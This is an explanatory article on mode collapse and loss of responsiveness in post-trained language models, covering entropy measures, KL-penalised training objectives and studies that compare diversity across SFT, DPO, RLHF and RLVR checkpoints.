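# Mode Collapse and Loss of Responsiveness in Heavily Aligned Language Models

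## What variety, coherence and responsiveness mean in a language model

Mode collapse occurs when a language model's answers concentrate on a few possibilities at the expense of others that are equally good or that the user asked for. It is a common side effect of post-training, in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful and safe assistant. A collapsed model may slip back into rhyme when the user wants free verse, or give the same "random" number every time. A related fault, loss of responsiveness, occurs when the answer stops depending on the prompt, so different questions get much the same reply.

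Neither fault is easy to notice in ordinary use. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated page on the website Gwern.net, explains that the same training often makes the default answer better, and that the lost variety shows only across a large collection of outputs. Someone who asks for one poem gets a good one, and would have to ask for fifty to notice that they are all more or less the same.

### A distribution over answers

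A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for", after which its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and computes a new distribution. If it draws "all", then "the" follows with probability 0.77. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers to any prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

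A setting called temperature changes the draw without changing the model. The network's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total so that they sum to 1. The *LLM literacy series*, teaching material from the University of New Mexico, explains that the temperature T divides every logit before the softmax step. A T below 1 widens the gaps between scores, and a T above 1 narrows them. For the four words above, T = 0.2 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to about 0.81, while T = 1.4 lowers it to about 0.39.

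Raising the temperature can only bring out alternatives that still have some probability. If one token has a probability of 99.99% at T = 1 and a single alternative has the rest, the first token still has about 99.86% at T = 1.4. This is why users of a collapsed model see so little change when they turn the temperature up.

### What each training stage does to the distribution

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered the question in two sentences and stopped. The base model's digressions are also a form of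 variety, but few users miss them.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability, token by token, of example answers written by people or other models. Lambert describes its main effect as teaching the question-and-answer format. SFT also has a built-in tendency to narrow the model's range of answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if the data contain one fixed answer for a prompt, the training loss is lowest when that answer has probability one. If the data contain many different answers to similar prompts, the best fit is a mixture of them, so the narrowing depends a good deal on how varied the examples are.

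Preference training uses judgements of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements, sample answers from the language model, score them and adjust the policy towards the higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the pairs themselves. Both aim at the same target:

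maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the one from which this stage started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and a smaller β weakens the penalty for moving. (Some papers, including Dierking and colleagues', use β for the inverse quantity.) The best policy under this objective reweights the reference model's answers exponentially by reward, which is one source of the narrowing. More training steps or a smaller β push the policy harder towards the rewarded behaviour, and "alignment pressure" is a convenient name for that push.

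Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that compares a final number with the known solution or runs a test on code. The model makes several attempts, the program scores them, and the update raises the probability of those that scored well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", because it reshapes attempts that the model already makes.

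The order of the stages varies. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI used SFT, then trained a reward model, then applied reinforcement learning. For R1, DeepSeek alternated SFT with reinforcement learning twice. According to Lambert, several developers now train specialist models and then distil them into one. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers of reasoning models and agents often leave out preference training. "Alignment" therefore covers several operations, and a measurement made after one of them may not hold for the others.

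### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy puts a number on variety. If answer z has probability p(z), then

H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

measured in bits. A certain answer has an entropy of 0, and four equally likely answers have 2 bits. The four continuations of "So long and thanks for" come to about 1.75 bits, a little under the maximum for four.

Measured entropy depends on which answers count as different. If every rewording counts, entropy mostly measures wording. For most purposes the useful unit is the mode, a cluster of answers that are the same in substance. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measures variety in fiction by labeling each generated story with attributes such as location, then taking the entropy of the labels. A thousand differently worded stories about the same fishing village would have zero entropy for location.

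A model answers many prompts, though, and variety across prompts is a separate matter from variety within one. Write X for the prompt and Z for the answer. H(Z) is the entropy of all the answers pooled together. H(Z|X), the within-input diversity, is the entropy of the answers to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that an answer reveals, on average, about which prompt produced it. That makes it a measure of responsiveness. A standard identity connects the three:

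H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Take four prompts, equally common, and four possible answers.

| How the model behaves | Pooled variety, H(Z) | Within-input diversity | Responsiveness, I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt has its own fixed answer | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Every prompt gets the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every prompt gets a random answer | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Prompts 1 and 2 draw at random from answers A and B; prompts 3 and 4 from C and D | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

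When each of the four prompts has its own fixed answer, every answer makes up a quarter of the pool, which gives 2 bits. The answer to a given prompt never varies, so within-input diversity is 0 and all 2 bits are responsiveness. Low variety per prompt can be healthy, as when the prompts are four sums and the model gives the correct total for each.

The table also shows that a single measure can mislead. Within-input diversity is 0 both for the model that answers every sum correctly and for one that always replies "42", while pooled variety is 2 bits both for the correct model and for one that guesses at random. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, apply the identity to the reasoning text of AI agents (models that act over many steps) and draw a similar lesson. Entropy that falls during training may only mean that the model has specialised in its task, and entropy can stay steady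 even when the reasoning has stopped depending on the input. They sort the combinations of entropy and input dependence into four regimes. High mutual information does not guarantee correct answers either, because a model that gave a different wrong total for each of the four sums would also score 2 bits.

Coherence is the degree to which a model's separate answers agree with one another, whether or not those answers are true. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into bias squared, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so a model that gives the same wrong answer on every run has an incoherence of 0, the lowest possible. Models can also fail inconsistently. In the paper's experiments, the longer the models reasoned, the more their errors came from variance.

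### Collapse, convergence, steerability and optionality

Healthy convergence narrows a model's output by removing wrong or unwanted answers, while leaving the model still able to produce valid alternatives. For example, a base model might give several different totals for 17 × 24, while a trained model gives 408. Mode collapse removes good answers as well. A model that suggests the same baby name to nearly every parent has collapsed, because no single name is the right answer.

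Measured diversity falls both when a model makes fewer errors and when it gives a narrower range of good answers, so a fall alone does not show which has happened. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separates the two on tasks that a program can mark, by measuring diversity among all of a model's answers and then among only the correct ones. Loss that disappears in the second measurement came from removing errors, and the rest is narrowing among good answers. The method needs a marking scheme, which poems and political opinions do not have. The result also depends on the baseline. Karouzos and colleagues compare a post-trained model with its own base model, whereas work on "generative monoculture", reviewed in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), compares a model's output with the range in the available training data. If the base model is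 already less diverse than its data, a post-trained model could show no loss in the first comparison but a loss in the second.

Steerability is the ability to adopt a perspective faithfully when instructed to. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may suggest a recipe with animal products by default but should switch once it knows the user is vegan. They distinguish a narrow default from a loss of steerability, and neither implies the other. A model can strongly favour one side of a question by default and still argue the opposite side well on request. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) also distinguish steering a model from drawing out what it already knows. Examples in a prompt can draw out a model's existing ability to translate, but writing an email in a particular person's style requires the model to follow new information over its own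 habits. They also separate covering the valid answers from matching a target distribution. A story writer may want a wide range of plots, while a pollster simulating a population needs each opinion to appear in the right proportion.

Optionality is the set of good alternatives that a model can still produce through resampling, new instructions or further training. For example, a programmer who dislikes the first solution can ask again and get one that works differently. A common partial measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. It measures whether the model can produce a correct answer, but not how many different correct answers it can produce.

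Further training is the least obvious of these routes, and its success depends heavily on the starting probability. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded several models for producing one exact film quotation. Near misses earned no credit, so the reward could have an effect only if the model produced the quotation during training. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and reached only 10%. Qwen3-8B produced it in none of 10,000 samples before training and in none afterwards.

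With partial credit for closeness to the target, Qwen3-1.7B climbed to nearly 50%. On one problem from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% correct to 10.2% with all-or-nothing reward, and to 92.2% when the reward also counted intermediate steps. But when the researchers first trained the model away from the correct answer until its measured rate was 0%, partial credit improved only the intermediate steps, and the final answer stayed at 0%. Optionality thus depends on the feedback available as well as on the model, and training can reinforce a rare answer much more readily than an absent one.

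### Three feedback loops

A loss of variety matters more when a model's output becomes its input or training data. Three of these recursive loops are common.

- A policy trains on its own samples. In RLVR and RLHF the model writes the attempts, the reward ranks them, and the updated model writes the next batch.
- A model trains on an earlier model's text, whether developers generated it on purpose or collected it from the web. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the main results: Shumailov and colleagues found that indiscriminate training on generated data makes the rare parts of the original distribution disappear, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid this by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it.
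- Output returns to the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. This happens in a small way with every token. It happens on a larger scale in the agents that Wang and colleagues study, whose earlier reasoning and actions become part of the context for the next turn. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) describes simulated characters whose daily prose stays varied while their lives remain stuck in the same stage, surroundings and relationships.

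Outside information can enter each loop through a checker, fresh human text or new observations, but whether it corrects an error depends partly on what the model still produces. High agreement among a model's answers may therefore leave these loops unable to correct themselves. Correction requires a better alternative to appear and a signal that favours it. High agreement makes the alternative rare, and it can also corrupt the signal if a system treats agreement as evidence of being right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking its single most likely answer.

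This is a hypothesis assembled from findings on different models and different loops, and no established theorem supports it. Some findings support it, such as the quotation that never appeared and so never earned a reward. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, adds that in recursive learning a hidden contraction and a growing inability to recover came before any visible decline in performance. Other findings count against a strong version of the hypothesis, since partial credit rescued rare answers and keeping real data in the mix prevented the loss of rare text. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) contains a related theorem, with a computer-checked proof, that under stated assumptions a recursive system can keep making locally valid updates in a cycle while meaningful progress stops. But the theorem does not cover the diversity of a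 language model's answers, and applying it to any real system requires further assumptions.

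## How much variety post-training removes, and at which stage

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), an early and much-cited post, attributed mode collapse to the wrong training method. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, a later version that follows instructions. The post is mostly a collection of examples.

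When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied nearly every time that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave a single next token more than 99% of the probability. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the prompt changed the favourite, usually to 33 or 42, and the favourite's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. Telling text-davinci-002 that a fair die had produced the number did not make its answers more random, but asking it to simulate a Python interpreter made them more random than davinci's.

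The sameness also persisted when janus rewrote parts of the answer about bugs and let the model continue from there. The continuation fit the new words for a sentence or so, then usually returned to the original conclusion, once word for word. At a temperature of 1.9, the output became incoherent without reaching a different opinion.

The post's title originally ended "due to RLHF". janus removed those words and added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a supervised method. According to the correction, janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the assumption that it was trained with RLHF.

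Other researchers at Conjecture then tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The fixation on 97 disappeared. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy, and on another prompt it had the lowest. The researchers concluded that RLHF was not the distinctive cause, and suggested that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, had preserved the RLHF model's variety.

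A few prompts about numbers could not settle the question, though. The researchers added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after they wrote their reply, did show lower entropy after RLHF. A commenter also objected that the measurement could miss repetition across stories. One heavily trained model had become known for ending its stories with a wedding party, yet such stories can look quite unpredictable token by token.

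### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

A fair test needs models that share a starting point and differ only in their training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) built such a set from LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on human-written summaries of Reddit posts (SFT), fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and applied RLHF to the SFT model with β = 0.05. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one, with no further training of the SFT model.

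With GPT-4 as the evaluator, RLHF beat SFT at summarising Reddit posts and also news articles, which the summarisation training had not included. Performance dropped by a similar amount on news for all the methods, so RLHF's advantage there mostly reflects its better performance on both datasets. The evidence that RLHF itself reduces this drop comes from a second group of models, trained to follow instructions. On multi-step instructions far from the training data, performance dropped clearly less with RLHF than with SFT.

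To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, measured differences in meaning with sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that are closer together for sentences with similar meanings), and used a classifier to look for contradictions. RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT summaries on the first two measures, but the contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference.

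When Kirk and colleagues compared one summary from each post, the gap between RLHF and SFT was far smaller. They read even this small gap as evidence that RLHF draws responses to different prompts towards one style. Best-of-16 showed no such drop on the first two measures, so the reward model's preferences alone do not explain it. But a small fall in pooled variety is weak evidence that a model has become less responsive to its prompts. If the scores were entropies, a small fall in pooled variety alongside a large fall in within-input diversity would mean that responsiveness had *risen*. They are not entropies, however, so one cannot be subtracted from the other.

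Raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, lowered both the quality of summaries and their variety for each post, even though a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work well on short texts but poorly on long answers. The evidence for the trade-off they report therefore comes from summarisation, where it also held for another model family, OPT, at several sizes.

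Because Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, their figures also leave out any variety that SFT had already removed from the base model.

### Simulated populations

Some social scientists have proposed using language models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments. Random variation is not enough for this, because people differ from one another in fairly stable ways. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether simulated people also differ in stable ways.

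Murthy and colleagues first tested models on matching words to colours. In an earlier human study, participants saw words such as "chalk" or "obligation" and chose the best match from 88 colours, twice for each word. If one person's two choices tend to be closer together than two different people's choices, the population contains real individual differences. The score measures that gap, and is zero when a person's choices vary as much as the whole group's. Humans scored 15.82 on average. With 199 words and 150 simulated subjects per model, no model reached the human score.

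The second task was to judge similarity, for instance whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering method used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a given word. For humans, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, about whom people disagree more. Only a few models reached the human level, and for most models the probability was no higher for politicians than for animals.

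The ten models, all with 7 billion parameters, formed five pairs, with one model in each pair having received more preference training than the other. That training lowered diversity on both tasks (regression coefficients of −0.495 for colours and −0.079 for concepts, both with p < 0.001), though the Gemma models were partial exceptions. Two of the less aligned models gave too many unusable colour codes, which left only three intact pairs for that task. As in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, most of the less aligned models had already been fine-tuned. They too fell short of human diversity, so preference training cannot be the whole explanation.

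Attempts to restore variety mostly added noise. Changing the prompt raised the colour score more than raising the temperature did, but unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, even with their words scrambled, raised it more than descriptions of a person's race, age, home town and job. On the similarity questions, the simulated subjects disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements did not divide them into groups with different concepts.

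### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

By 2025, studies had attributed the loss of variety to different stages. Karouzos and colleagues list work that traces it to DPO in storytelling, to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, published through EleutherAI, also found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of single tokens and of whole outputs differently. These studies used different training data as well as different methods, so it is hard to tell whether the data or the methods were responsible.

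The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint from every training stage of Olmo 3, its open model family, which allows a closer comparison. Karouzos and colleagues examined 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, comprising one base model and three series of models trained from it.

- The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR follow.
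- The Instruct line answers directly. Its SFT stage starts from the Think checkpoint that has just finished SFT, and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then goes through DPO and RLVR too.
- The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

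The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, fiction and questions about contested values. Each task usually has 500 prompts. Every model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing them. They measured variety in four ways: a count of distinct word sequences (EAD), the average distance between sentence embeddings (SBERT), a contradiction score (NLI) and the Vendi score. The Vendi score converts the embedding distances into an effective number of different answers, so it nearly always agrees with SBERT and does not independently confirm it.

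The table gives the average change in SBERT diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The SBERT score fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The 16 answers to a prompt were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers before post-training and about 1.8 after. Some of this variety was lost because the models gave fewer wrong answers.

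The −38 for Instruct is measured against the base model, but that line began from a checkpoint that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Its own SFT stage therefore *raised* diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. Across tasks, it recovered a median of 40% of what the Think data had removed. On TruthfulQA the recovery was almost complete, with diversity rising from 0.119 to 0.327 against a base score of 0.353. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the retrained model was slightly less varied than the checkpoint it started from.

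Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in the Think line to its two teachers, which are closely related and so supply a narrow range of answers. The loss was especially large on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, where SFT alone removed 75% of the base model's diversity. The researchers advise developers who value variety to draw their examples from more models, trained in different ways.

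DPO removed much less diversity from the Think line than from the Instruct line, but Think also had much less left to remove. As a share of the diversity left when it began, DPO removed about 11% from Think and 37% from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has narrowed, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it would write anyway, so each comparison changes it only a little. Some tasks differ from these averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased the Instruct line's diversity by 21% of the base level, and the RL stage then removed 37%.

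The RL-Zero models learned less than Think and Instruct, which weakens the case for skipping SFT and DPO. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Their fiction kept nearly all of the base model's variety, and a GPT-4.1 mini judge rated it about as good as the base model's. The same judge preferred stories from Think and Instruct in about 97% of comparisons. At least part of the variety that the RL-Zero models kept therefore reflects how little the training changed them.

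Think and Instruct ended with similar levels of variety despite their different routes. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when and how sharply variety disappears, while the final level depends more on the training algorithm. That inference goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Both lines passed through the same narrowed SFT checkpoint, so their similar endpoints are not independent results.

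### Wording, meaning and written reasoning

Post-training can make a model vary its wording more while saying fewer different things. On prompts for short stories, the Think line's EAD score, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training, while its SBERT score, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among the 16 dropped from 6.9 to 2.6.

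Some of the rise in EAD may reflect less repetition within individual answers. EAD also falls when a single answer repeats itself, so a repetitive base model would start with a low score. Sampling settings also affect the Score. The study ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, but raising the base model's temperature to its recommended 1.0, with the matching cutoff for unlikely tokens, increased its EAD on the story prompts from 0.23 to 0.36.

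Fine-tuning can also make a model's output more varied in substance but less varied in wording. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on human feedback on essays, and its comments became more varied in type but drew on a smaller and more repetitive vocabulary. The model also exaggerated its human teachers' habit of asking questions, which appeared in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of those in the training data.

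A third measure, the contradiction score, is above 1 when a model's answers contradict one another more than they agree. On PRISM, the final Think model scored 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. Think's answers therefore still contradicted one another more than they agreed, although they had become very similar in embedding space. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or inconsistency.

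They also tested whether written reasoning was causing the sameness by giving each Think model an empty reasoning section and making it answer at once. Variety did not return on most tasks, although accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The researchers conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and that users cannot undo it by turning reasoning off.

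The claim that suppressing reasoning *never* increases diversity is too strong, because the paper's own figures show increases on three summarisation tasks, which its text does not mention. On summaries of Reddit posts, switching off reasoning raised SBERT diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, and the third task showed a smaller increase. On the other twelve tasks the score changed by less than 0.06 in either direction. The claim does hold for useful variety, since the judge preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones only 12.5% of the time with reasoning off, down from 38.2%.

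### Other models and sizes

Results from one model family at one size cannot show that these percentages are typical, or even that SFT usually does the most damage. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that the stage with the larger effect differed between two sizes of OLMo 2, the previous generation of the same family. They measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, by exponentiating the average entropy per token. On a story-writing task, SFT reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

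Yang and colleagues also examined a separate set of released checkpoints, in which several kinds of preference training started from the same SFT model. SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kirk and colleagues used for RLHF, each reduced it further to about 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new preferences on the model's latest answers avoided part of this further loss. SFT caused most of the narrowing in two of these three cases. None of the three supports the original suspicion that RLHF was the main cause, though they all come from one type of task.

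The effect of the last stage varies too. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, gave a separate base model a set of answers one at a time and measured how well the earlier ones helped it predict the next. If the answers share a pattern, each new one becomes less surprising. The score multiplies the remaining surprise by a measure of plausibility, so random text does not count as diverse. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score fell at every stage, from base to SFT to DPO to RLVR. In the Think line of Olmo 3, RLVR had brought back a little diversity. The two studies differ in model generation, training data, prompts and metric, any of which could explain the disagreement.

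Post-training narrows the opening words of an answer most. Yang and colleagues found that aligned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models overall, and up to ten times lower in the opening words (from 12 to 1.2). When they let a small aligned model supply single words wherever a large base model was unsure, mostly near the beginning, the base model's branching factor dropped too. They take this as a sign that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings, such as "Sure", after which even the base model has few ways to continue. If they are right, much of the lost variety is still in the network, and a different opening might recover it. Karouzos and colleagues failed to restore variety by removing the reasoning, but this does not rule out the possibility, because that is only one way to change how an answer begins.

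The role of the data is the least certain part of the Olmo 3 result. Think and Instruct differ in their number of teachers, but also in whether the examples contain reasoning, which tasks they cover, which preference pairs follow and which checkpoint SFT starts from. The evidence shows that the same sequence of methods can remove variety at very different points. The number of teachers is a plausible explanation, but nobody in these studies tested it directly by training models that differed only in that number.

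## Why the training objective and the preference data favour a few answers

Even a perfectly trained model could give a narrow range of answers. RLHF, DPO and much of RLVR use a KL-penalised objective that has an exact solution. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, at the settings developers commonly use, this solution often puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. More computing power or better optimisation would only bring a model closer to that solution.

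### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, R(y) is the reward for answer y. The KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over answers drawn from π, with natural logarithms. The best policy follows in three steps.

1. Put the reward and the penalty under one average: E_π[R(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)].
2. Take out a factor of −β: −β · E_π[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β))].
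3. Divide π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) by its total over all answers, Z, to make it a probability distribution, π*. The objective is now −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z.

The last term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when the policy equals

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but it cancels in a comparison of two answers:

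log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β

The first term on the right measures how much more likely one answer is than the other under the reference model. The second is the difference in their rewards, magnified by 1/β. The same equation holds for whole modes if every answer in a mode has the same reward, because a mode's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities.

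### Reward gaps, ties and the role of β

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one gets a reward 0.1 higher than the other. With the penalty weight β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the better answer becomes about 2.7 × 10^43 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1, it would become only 2.7 times as likely. A reward model's scores rarely tie exactly, so when the penalty is weak, even a trivial difference between the scores of two good poems determines which one the model writes.

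In RLVR, the checker usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Because correct answers earn the same reward, their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 30%, another correct answer 2% and a wrong answer 68%. When β is small, the wrong answer almost disappears and the correct ones end at about 94% and 6%. The rarer correct answer has tripled its share, but the more common one is still 15 times as likely.

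GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. The reference model in this example does not meet that demanding standard either. If variety is measured only among correct answers, as in Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints, the ideal solution loses none, because it removes errors without changing the balance between good answers.

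Real training can do worse than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Many runs kept both numbers when the researchers rescaled the rewards to favour rarer correct answers. The formula predicts that the original ratio of 1s to 2s should survive, so it cannot explain the runs that ended on 2. Something in training must have added to the imbalance, and a likely cause is the limited number of samples in each update.

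When answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one is favoured. In one of the paper's simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while a rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The common answer is therefore e^1.9 ≈ 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The two become equally likely when 0.25/β = 1.9, or β ≈ 0.132.

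| β | Likelier answer | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Common, reward 0.75 | 4.1 |
| 0.15 | Common, reward 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.132 | Neither | 1 |
| 0.10 | Rare, reward 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | Rare, reward 1.0 | about 11 billion |

Both answers stay reasonably common, with neither more than three times as likely as the other, only when β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. Using a strong penalty to keep variety also keeps bad answers. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a higher β gave better coverage of the good answers but left more probability on the poor ones.

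Experiments do not always match the formula. It predicts that a larger β will keep answers more varied, but in Kirk and colleagues' experiments a larger β made summaries less varied. The formula describes the result of fully optimising the objective, whereas a real run stops early, samples only some of the possible answers, and changes the probabilities of all of them through shared weights.

### Forward and reverse KL

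A popular explanation of mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence used in training. For a policy π and a target distribution p, the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ p) averages over the policy's answers, so the penalty for ignoring part of the target is small. The forward divergence KL(p ‖ π) averages over the target's answers, so the penalty for ignoring any part of it is large. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering. RLHF uses a reverse KL penalty, so it seems to follow that the penalty causes the collapse and that reversing its direction would help.

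The contrast between reverse KL favouring one peak and forward KL covering several comes from fitting distributions that are too simple for their targets. A single bell curve cannot match a target with two peaks, so its best fit sits on one peak under reverse KL and stretches across both under forward KL. But a distribution flexible enough to match both peaks will do so under either divergence, because each reaches zero only at a perfect match. GX-Chen and colleagues show this with a set of freely adjustable probabilities, which is much closer to a language model than a bell curve is.

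Another mistake in the popular account is to confuse the penalty, which measures the policy's distance from the reference model, with the whole objective, which measures its distance from π*. A flexible policy that reaches the optimum has the same large peaks as π*, whether π* has one or two.

In Lambert's illustration, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) preserves a model's earlier abilities less well than reinforcement learning does. This also weakens the popular account, because SFT amounts to minimising a forward divergence and so might be expected to preserve them better. SFT moves probability onto the new examples and away from the model's earlier behaviour, while reinforcement learning can shift probability towards a new behaviour and leave the old one intact.

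Fine-tuning on filtered samples also poses a difficulty for the account. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on its own high-reward samples approximates forward KL towards a high-reward target. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, and janus documented the sameness of that model's outputs.

Using forward KL as the penalty changes the solution to

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

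where Λ is whatever number above the highest reward makes the probabilities sum to 1. Correct answers with equal rewards still keep their proportions from the reference model. Unequal rewards still favour the better answer, though much less steeply. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a β of 0.001 now gives 99.5% and 0.5%. That is a ratio of 200, compared with e^100 under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.1 the direction hardly matters, with ratios of 2.4 and 2.7.

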